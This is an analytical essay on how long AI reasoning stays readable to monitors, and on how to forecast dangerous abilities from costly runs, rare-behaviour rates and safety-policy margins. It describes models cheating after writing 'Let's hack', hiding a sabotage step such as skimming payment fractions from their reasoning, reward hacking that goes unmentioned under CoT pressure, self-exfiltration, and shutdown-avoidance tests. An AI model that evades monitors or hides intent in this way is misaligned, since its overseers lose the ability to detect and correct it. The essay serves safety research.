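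draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, attempted this in December. Across many models, lower perplexity went with higher no-CoT capability, as OpenAI had found. Architecture could add a further improvement, and draganover thinks it did so in Astra. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary on a news site that an AI writes, gives the size of the effect. On one benchmark, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line that fits the models before it. On another, GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above. In OpenAI's own chart Astra appears to be on the trend, but OpenAI had included Astra when it drew the line.

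That choice can make a big difference. Suppose four models, each better at prediction than the last by the same amount, score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a no-CoT test. The line through them predicts 5 for the next model. If that model scores 8, it is 3 points above the trend. But a line fitted to all five models is steeper and predicts 6.8, so the new model appears to be only 1.2 points above. Models at the end of the range influence the line most, and Astra is at the end.

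Leaving Astra out is therefore the right way to test whether it is unusual, but 6.6 standard deviations is weaker evidence than it sounds. The figure compares Astra's distance from the line with the typical distance of earlier models. If those models happen to lie close to the line, even a modest gap will equal many standard deviations. The line also may not stay straight at perplexities that no earlier model had reached, and contamination could have raised Astra's score on some tests.

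The pattern of Astra's successes is some evidence that depth mattered. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher performance on tasks that need many steps in sequence. Astra made no mistakes on problems that required up to ten lookups, each depending on the previous result. Extra layers, or extra runs through the same layers, should help with this kind of task. Contaminated mathematics problems wouldn't explain this result, but a better base model might, because it could learn to fit more steps into the layers it has.

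The two explanations also overlap. Recurrent depth probably improves a model's predictions, which lowers its perplexity, so part of its effect would count as "intelligence" in OpenAI's account. The gap that draganover measured would include only what the loops add beyond that. Most likely, better pretraining explains much of the gain, and something else, quite possibly the loops, added to it. OpenAI could settle this by training two models that are identical except that one has loops, and publishing the perplexity and no-CoT horizon of each.

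The cause of the rise in no-CoT capability affects how much warning people can expect before the next jump. If the cause is better pretraining, the capability will rise at every company that improves its base models, and outsiders can follow it through published perplexity figures. If the cause is loops, a company can shorten the lead time in a single release by adding more of them, and outsiders won't be able to detect this from perplexity alone. According to Barlark's summary, draganover estimates that an internal OpenAI model can already do 25-minute tasks (range 15 to 50 minutes) without visible reasoning, and will reach an hour in 2027 if the trend continues.

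## Can people read the reasoning in time to act on it?

A model's reasoning is a useful warning only if it is readable text, someone saves it, and it reaches a person who can act on it. The monitoring window is the part of the lead time in which all three conditions hold, so a two-year lead time in contest mathematics gives people less than two years to respond.

Let L be the lead time, d the delay before a person who can act first reads the reasoning, and q the time at which models stop reasoning in readable text. Each counts in months from the day a model first does the task with CoT. The window is

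W = min(L, q) − d

In an invented example, L is 24 months. The developer's staff read the reasoning after 1 month, which gives them a window of 23 months. Outside evaluators first see it after 8 months, when the model goes on sale, so their window is 16 months. If developers switch to latent reasoning in month 15, the windows shrink to 14 months for the staff and 7 for the evaluators. A defence that takes 10 months to build would then be ready in time if work began when the staff first read the reasoning, but not if it began when the evaluators did.

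### Who sees the reasoning, and when

Outsiders can learn about a new kind of model long after a lab's staff do. In mid-2023, OpenAI got the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, according to its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). The public first saw such a model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI may not yet have had a model as good as o1 in mid-2023, but its staff knew what kind of model was coming more than a year before the public did.

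Anthropic's strongest models also run inside the company first. In December 2026 it published a chart with three internal models, from August, September and November, none of them on sale. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best model on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic does publish risk reports that cover unreleased models. One such model, called Model 2 in the August report, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. But the August report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this delay would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month.

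Releasing a model doesn't always let outsiders read its full reasoning, because developers often show customers only a summary of the CoT, and a summary can leave out the one sentence that matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the company's own models with three outside models whose full CoT was available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was ten months old by then, and two built on Chinese models that anyone can download.

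Korbak and colleagues warn that if every customer could see the full CoT, embarrassing passages would put developers under pressure to train it to look safe. That training could make the CoT a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. They don't recommend either showing or hiding it. Giving outside evaluators private access would avoid most of that pressure, but everyone else who might need the warning still couldn't read the CoT.

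Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers may hold the only copy of its reasoning. Britain's NCSC described attackers who were using such models, among others. If one of these attackers discovered a new ability in an old model, the existing-model claim would hold, but only the attacker would read the reasoning, even if it was clear.

People have far less time to stop an attack in progress than to prepare for the next model. In its fastest run, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range in just over five hours, so a person who checked the logs the next morning would be too late to stop it. Only an automatic monitor that can interrupt the model is fast enough.

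### Signs of ability and signs of intent

When an evaluator tells a model to break into a test network, the resulting pages of attack planning show that the model can attack networks, but not that it would do so unasked. If another model writes "Let's sabotage" while doing office work and then fails at the sabotage, its developer learns about the model's intentions but very little about its abilities.

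The reasoning-first claim is about what a model can do, and people can often see that from the result alone, such as whether it got into a network. The CoT helps them interpret the result. It may show that the model remembered the answer or exploited a bug in the test. Korbak and colleagues list such discoveries among the existing uses of CoT.

Monitors in everyday use mainly check the reasoning for signs that the model intends harm. They may miss cases where only the user does. A criminal can describe an attack as a security exercise, and the model will then treat it as one in its reasoning.

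### Needing to reason aloud and tending to

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's chain of thought (CoT) might reveal what it is doing. One is necessity. Some tasks take more sequential steps than the model can manage without CoT, so it has to do part of the work in the text. The other is propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even on tasks it could do without CoT.

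The reasoning-first claim rests only on models' need for CoT, not on their tendency to use it. Until a model can do the task without CoT, every model that does it has to write out some reasoning. The lead time ends once a model no longer has to. Models may still write out their reasoning after that, and a monitor may still catch it, but a model could also do the task without writing any. The tendency to write out reasoning could also fade if a developer penalizes long CoTs in training to save money, or if a model learns that someone is reading them.

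Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and monitors that read the CoT have caught misbehaviour that monitors of actions alone missed. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this success came from necessity rather than propensity. Much of it may have come from propensity, since a model hardly needs to write "Let's hack" to cheat.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, it can leave out the incriminating part. For example, a model might reason at length to write a payment program and sabotage it by sending every leftover fraction of a cent to the wrong account. The chain of thought will cover the program's structure, the tests and the rounding rule, but the decision to steal takes only one step and may never appear. If it doesn't, a reader would find only a line about where to put the remainders, which looks like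 ordinary engineering.

A task as a whole can be far beyond a model's no-CoT capability while the harmful part is well within it. The more a model can do in a single pass, the more of a plan it can keep out of the text, and Astra can already solve contest problems in a single pass. A deception that lasts for weeks is harder to hide, because the model has to keep track of what it has told to whom. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe risks probably require this kind of planning, for example when a model tries to copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, but they call the question open. Models can also control what appears in their CoT to some extent when told to, and training can strengthen this ability, as Pachocki and colleagues found.

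### A smaller model that reasons for longer

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 paper that OpenAI's announcement describes, tries to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of the model's behaviour, and tests this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

In some evaluations, researchers change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to the question, and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the hint changed the answer. In others, experts list every valid way to solve a problem, such as the theorems that lead to a proof, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict a property of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model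 cheated to get its code through the tests.

The charts use a score called G-mean²:

G-mean² = share of true cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it leaves alone

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of the work at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though not on every test. Monitors did very badly at detecting reasoning about flattering the user. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This is encouraging for the reasoning-first claim, because a model at the limit of its ability will usually reason at length.

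The researchers then asked whether a weaker model that reasons for longer is easier to oversee than an equally capable stronger one. A larger network does more computing for each token, so it can work out more before it writes anything. They trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. They compared monitorability where two models had the same average score on three standard tests.

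The smaller model with the longer CoT was generally easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. If the larger model costs five times as much per token and the smaller one writes ten times as many tokens, each answer from the smaller model costs twice as much and may take longer to arrive. Choosing the smaller model also means giving up some ability, because the larger model would produce slightly better answers if the extra compute were spent on longer reasoning. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax".

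This is probably the closest test so far of whether abilities are easier to oversee when they come from older models that reason at length. It also gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff in following Christiano's advice to use weaker models with more visible steps. But the small models had the same training recipe as the large ones, whereas an older model would usually have had less reinforcement learning. That difference may not matter much, since monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. The test also used only one training run per model, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern.

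More seriously, the trade works only where the smaller model can reach the same ability. If a large model at full effort is the first to manage some attack, there is no smaller one to use instead. Developers can then only try to learn more from the large model's CoT. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it did something "sketchy", gave monitors more information, especially when the model had reasoned briefly the first time. Most of that information came from the CoT the model wrote before answering the follow-up, rather than from the answer itself. The method requires the original conversation, which is another reason to store it.

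In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues had made a more pessimistic forecast in November. The two views are compatible because the forecast was based partly on the effects of better pretraining, while the 2025 runs had given little reason to worry about reinforcement learning.

### Reporting what models can do in silence

Schulz (2025) describes how a developer could use necessity in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capability without CoT, then that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability it has with CoT. The second step fails if the model reasons in internal numbers or if its text no longer means what it seems to mean. Schulz distinguishes text that drifts away from ordinary language, messages hidden in innocent-looking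 text, and reasoning too alien for people to follow.

The first part of the argument requires measuring no-CoT capability. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this with 43 benchmarks from different fields. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' no-CoT horizons relate to their perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how new designs affect monitoring. It covers looped networks and systems in which agents send each other internal numbers instead of written messages, which would make their messages as unreadable as their internal reasoning.

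These proposals would take few resources and would let outsiders estimate how much lead time is left, but they wouldn't lengthen it. Most of the benchmarks also measure harmless skills, while Schulz's argument depends on tests of dangerous ones, including the small incriminating steps that a model could leave out of a long CoT. Results for one model are also poor predictors of results for the next. AISI estimates that Astra alone multiplied the best no-CoT horizon in mathematics by almost seven, so a developer would have needed at least that large a margin for its safety case to still hold after the release.

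### A limit on how well models predict text

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed going further. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitors. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. This is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural, as they normally are in machine-learning research.

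A limit on perplexity would act on the main known cause of better reasoning without a chain of thought. It would also cover progress that a limit on training compute would miss. Tenobrus, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration has come from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, 机器之心 reported. A compute limit at that level would have allowed all of those models.

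Companies would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.2, and if the other splits it into 15, its log-perplexity is 0.8. The second would hit a common limit much sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, if both companies tested their models on the same text.

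Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on perplexity would be good but prefer other ways of slowing down. One of their worries is that a company could cheat by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. They also note that Pachocki had already conceded four problems, including that perplexity doesn't measure progress after pretraining.

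Anthropic's reply focuses on that last problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives figures for the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

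Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people want. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments, among the thousands it has for reinforcement learning, contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then leap ahead once the limit was lifted, much as in Christiano's overhang.

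The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a strong objection to a limit on loss if the goal is to limit capability itself. It matters less if the goal is to keep the monitoring window open, because o3's gains over GPT-4o came with long written reasoning. If a limit on loss held back no-CoT capability while reinforcement learning kept raising what models could do with CoT, lead times would get longer. But more reinforcement learning could also give models more reason to misbehave and more control over what they write, so the CoT might stay readable for years while becoming less trustworthy.

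If Astra's design really did improve its no-CoT capability beyond what its perplexity predicts, a limit on perplexity alone wouldn't fully hold back that capability either. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring bears most directly on whether people can read the reasoning in time to act on it.

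*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion about banning reasoning in internal numbers, considers a rule with no fixed threshold. A company could keep building stronger models as long as people could still audit them, either through the CoT or by interpreting the network's internals. If a new architecture or training on the CoT had broken monitoring, the company could undo that change and continue. If CoT monitoring had broken down because models had become too capable, the company would have to get interpretability working before it continued. This rule is tied directly to what Pachocki's limit is meant to protect, but someone would have to decide whether a model had passed the audit, which is harder to agree on than a number.

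### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers could also try to train models to write more useful CoTs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the CoT C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

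I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a reader of the CoT can predict which it will be with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the CoT carries 0.53 bits of information.

The researchers tried this training on three models whose CoTs had become harder to monitor. One had learned to write compressed CoTs, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged CoTs, the training made unsafe answers easier to predict and made the final answer depend more on the CoT.

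Developers have good reason to be careful with any training that rewards or penalizes the CoT. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4, in which Google analysed a small training run where the reward process had access to the model's CoT. The model increasingly used tricks to earn reward without doing the task properly, and the share of these tricks that went unmentioned in the CoT rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a similar run where the CoT was hidden from the reward process, that share stayed about the same.

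Anwar and colleagues avoid the most obvious version of this problem. Their reward needs no monitor and doesn't depend on whether the CoT looks safe, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look harmless. But the reward may also give the model no reason to reveal a harmful purpose. The CoT behind the payment program could earn a high reward by predicting every line of the code, including the rounding rule, without mentioning who would get the money.

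## Can a costly run of today's model forecast the next one?

Developers can look for a dangerous ability before it turns up in ordinary use. They can run an existing model on a much larger budget than customers normally pay for, record what it can do, and estimate when that will become cheap. If new abilities do appear first in weaker models that work for longer, such a run gives an early look at what later models will do routinely.

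The estimate needs the cost of the run today (P₀), the price at which the ability would count as routine (P₁), and the factor r by which the price of a fixed level of performance falls each year. The time left, in years, is

t = log(P₀/P₁) ÷ log r

Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in a widely used program, but only in a run that costs $10,000. If the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, the same result will cost $1,000 after one year, $100 after two and $10 after three. An intelligence agency might pay $10,000 for one good flaw. At $10, a criminal could search hundreds of programs for a few thousand dollars. If defenders think the danger becomes serious at $100, they have two years to prepare.

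Much of the fall in price comes from newer models doing the same work for less, so the forecast covers those models as well as the one tested. The formula also shows how far ahead the forecast reaches. If prices fall tenfold a year, a run with ten times the usual budget forecasts one year ahead, and a run with 100 times forecasts two.

### How fast do prices fall?

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching certain scores on six benchmarks had fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctorate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and the fastest falls were all recent. But these were prices per token, and reasoning models use many more tokens. If the price per token falls 40-fold and a model writes ten times as many tokens, each answer becomes only four times cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is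 the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and suggests that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

A later Epoch AI analysis measured the cost of reaching a given score instead of the price per token. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that this cost fell 13-fold a year on average, with falls of 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. For programming, the halving time reported in *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* is equivalent to a 64-fold fall a year.

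| Source of the rate | Fall per year | $10,000 run costs $100 after | $10,000 run costs $10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026, low end | 5-fold | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Worked example | 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025, science questions | 40-fold | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* | 64-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
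| Epoch AI, 2025, fastest | 900-fold | 8 months | 1.0 year |

A forecast based on an average rate can underestimate how quickly prices fall at first. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest when a model has just reached a new level of performance, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold. If the rate declines smoothly over those two years, the $10,000 run will cost about $270 after one year, compared with $770 at a constant 13-fold a year. The price will reach $100 after about 16 months, which gives defenders who relied on the average about five months less than they expected.

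Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. One reader commented that some of the fall in prices may also come from companies selling at a loss. Another pointed out that finished work costs more than a benchmark answer, because someone has to pay for failed attempts, checks and human approval.

The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME. Developers often make models cheaper by training small ones to imitate large ones, but Epoch AI warns that these small models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The cost of breaking into an unfamiliar network may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given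 benchmark score.

### A forecast that was too slow

The philosopher Toby Ord made such a forecast in January 2025, a month after the o3 preview's expensive run on coloured-grid puzzles. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he estimated that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold and compute gets about 1.4 times cheaper, so the cost of the result falls about fourfold. The run had cost roughly 1,000 times as much as paying a person, so he expected it to take about five years to become economical. A model on sale within a year did slightly better at about 1/390 of the price, a drop that would have taken more than four years at Ord's rate.

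The costly run did show what was coming, but the forecast put it much too late. The starting price was also uncertain. Ord (2025) noted in April that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 run had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle. A tenfold error in the starting price moves a forecast by 20 months if prices fall fourfold a year, and by 11 months if they fall 13-fold a year.

Ord mainly argued that people were misreading the charts. OpenAI had plotted accuracy against the logarithm of compute, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Suppose an answer costs $1 at 20% accuracy, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. Reaching 80% then costs $1,000 per answer, but on a logarithmic axis the rise looks like a straight line with three equal steps. On an ordinary axis, the first 20-point gain would take up less than 1% of the width and the last would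 take up 90%.

A straight line on such a chart doesn't show that a model is using its compute well. Ord compared OpenAI's results with an experiment in which researchers ran models repeatedly, up to thousands of times, and kept the best answer. The line for those results also looked fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. He wanted developers to test old and new models at overlapping budgets, which OpenAI hadn't done in its comparison of o1 and o3 on the puzzles. Forecasters need the same data, because one expensive success doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded for a tenth of the price.

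Ord would be more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper line than by the same accuracy at a lower price. That is a reasonable way to judge a new method, but a steady fall in price makes an expensive ability routine. Epoch AI raised a similar objection to a later essay in which Ord argued that inference costs would be a lasting burden. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, it would cost $500 two years later at the fast end of Epoch AI's range.

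Some results are worth a very high price. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a single $100,000 query that solves an open research problem. An attacker with one valuable target may also think a high price is worth paying.

### Forecasting from rare successes

Price trends can't forecast an ability that never appears in testing. But a model that fails every test may still have a small chance of success, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such small chances to predict what will happen over many more queries. Developers typically test a model with hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. If one query in a million produces some dangerous output, a test with 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding it. A billion queries would produce it about a thousand times.

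In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated the probability that another model would respond to each request with a particular harmful answer. They didn't need to sample millions of answers, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

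The requests most likely to succeed matter most. Let Q(n) be the probability of success that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log₁₀ Q(n) = A × n^(−β)

where A and β are constants that they estimated from the ten most successful requests in a small test. For example, suppose one request in 100 succeeds with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with at least 10⁻⁴. Multiplying n by ten has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, a fall of one third. The next two exponents will then be 2.67 and 1.78, so a test with 1,000 requests predicts that the best of 100,000 will succeed about 1.7% of the time. An attacker who found that request could succeed just by repeating it.

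When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the best of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

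They also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking each for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the best request would work more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model thousands of job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points.

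These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the new queries were always of the same kind as the old ones. Real attackers change their approach when something fails. Jones and colleagues also kept the model the same, so their method predicts what people will see in a released model as they use it more. It therefore applies directly to the claim about existing models, but by itself it predicts nothing about the next model.

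A forecaster could track how a small success rate changes from model to model. If three successive models succeed at some attack once in 100,000 attempts, once in 10,000 and once in 1,000, the next may succeed once in 100. A test with 100 attempts would probably have missed the ability in the first three models and, at that rate, would have a 63% chance of finding it in the fourth.

### When the forecast fails

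A success in a costly run is much better evidence about the next model than a failure. If a model does something for $10,000, the ability exists and will probably cost less to use over time. If the model fails, its successor might still succeed cheaply. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, would have been a bad reason to think the danger was years away, because GPT-6 Astra soon succeeded there in every completed run.

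New training methods, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1, cause the same problem. Forecasters should therefore use a successful run to estimate the latest date at which an ability will become cheap, but they shouldn't use a failed run to estimate the earliest date.

Without a good way to check the results, nobody can tell whether a costly run succeeded. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects more inference compute to help most with tasks whose answers people can verify objectively, such as some mathematics and programming. Forecasts from costly runs are therefore likely to be better for cyberattacks, where success is easier to check, than for biology.

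A test run can also be too small. With prices falling 13-fold a year, a run at ten times the usual budget forecasts only 11 months ahead, and small budgets are especially likely to miss abilities on long tasks. But spending more doesn't always help. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau, so a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to use most of a budget 100,000 times larger. Evaluators can check for this by comparing results at several budgets. If the last few increases didn't improve the results, the model has reached its own limit, and spending more won't show what its successor can do.

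Even a correct price forecast doesn't show whether people will be able to read the reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost had fallen roughly threefold, and the amount of text to read almost ninefold. The expensive early run may therefore be the best chance to study how a model does something dangerous.

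### What Ord infers for governance

Some laws single out AI models by the compute used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ord suggests a rough rule for how inference compute affects this approach:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference compute

Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 0.7 to the exponent. If someone gives a model trained with 10²⁴ operations 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the exponent becomes 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model may perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷ operations. Few people could afford this for every task, but using it for a few important ones would be enough. Lawmakers could count inference compute toward the threshold too, but then the same model would be above or below it depending on how people used it.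 *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines this problem for a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

High running costs could also give society time to prepare. If the first AI systems that match human workers cost more than those workers, researchers could study them and governments could see demonstrations before companies used them widely. A system that needs 100 times as much inference compute per task can also do only 1% as many tasks at once on the same chips.

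This delay offers less protection against a single disastrous misuse. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that someone who steals a model still has to pay to run it, which makes theft less attractive to anyone planning a large commercial service. But someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers, and extra inference compute lets more models provide them.

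Ord's other scenario matters more for the reasoning-first claim. A developer can run a model at great expense, collect its best answers and train the next model to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way. Its network chose moves with the help of a search through possible continuations, then learned to predict the moves the search selected. The improved network guided the next search, and DeepMind repeated the process many times. The final system was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and even the lower rating is about that of a human professional.

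If this works as well for language models, a costly run would help create the next model as well as forecast it. The next model might then need far less written reasoning for the same tasks, which would shorten the lead time. Ord doesn't know whether it will work, but notes that a company could go through many rounds before releasing anything. He therefore thinks requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for increasing them would be very valuable.

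### How much margin do safety policies leave?

A developer that tests a model today has to allow for what users will get out of it later. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, did this with a margin. The company would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute. By Ord's rule, a user could use up that buffer by spending about 13 times as much on each task.

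The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lengthened the interval between tests to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A later version allowed a model to stay under the ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's original policy. The framework aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with a buffer to cover the time between tests.

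Early versions of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI. Since February 2026, the policy has relied heavily on regular risk reports. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers when these reports are due, what they contain and how outsiders review them. Under its current framework, Google tries to build the allowance into its tests by using suitable scaffolds and inference compute.

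The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with later improvements most directly. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. The code lets them choose the size of the margin. They also agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance because a model has gained new tools or more inference compute. For their most capable models, they generally have to update the report at least every six months.

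A developer could use E, the improvement that users make to a model after its release, to set a safety margin. Suppose a dangerous capability requires an ability of 154, and the developer tests its model with $100 per task. If a serious attacker might spend $10,000 per task and the model gains 2 points from each tenfold increase, the larger budget adds 4 points. If better scaffolds have typically added 1 more, the model would have to score below 149 in the developer's test to stay below 154 after release. The developer would have to remeasure the gain from extra budget for each model, since newer models often make better use of it.

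### Retesting released models

Some older models are tested again. AISI ran Sol on its hardest range alongside the newer Astra models, and OpenAI retested Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a better scaffold. In both cases, a new range or scaffold was already available. Retesting only on a fixed schedule would be too slow, because the Duke scaffold that let an existing Claude model nearly master one of the ARC-AGI-3 games appeared in the same month as the games themselves.

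A useful schedule would combine regular dates with events that trigger an extra test. One trigger could be a public scaffold that improves an older model's results by more than the developer's margin allowed for. Evaluators would need to keep the old model and the original test available, and choose the budgets before seeing any results. They should try the new scaffold at both the old budget and a much larger one, to separate the effect of better tools from that of more money, and publish the runs that fail.

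The computing for cyberattack tests would be cheap. At Astra's median cost of $429 per run on AISI's hardest range, ten runs with each of three older models would cost about $13,000. In biology, repeating a laboratory trial with novices whenever a new scaffold came out would be far harder. Evaluators there would have to rely mostly on written tests and repeat the expensive trials only when test scores rose sharply.

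The developer also has to be able to act on the result. If an older model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, a company that runs it on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. A company that publishes the model's parameters can't take them back, so it needs a larger safety margin before release.
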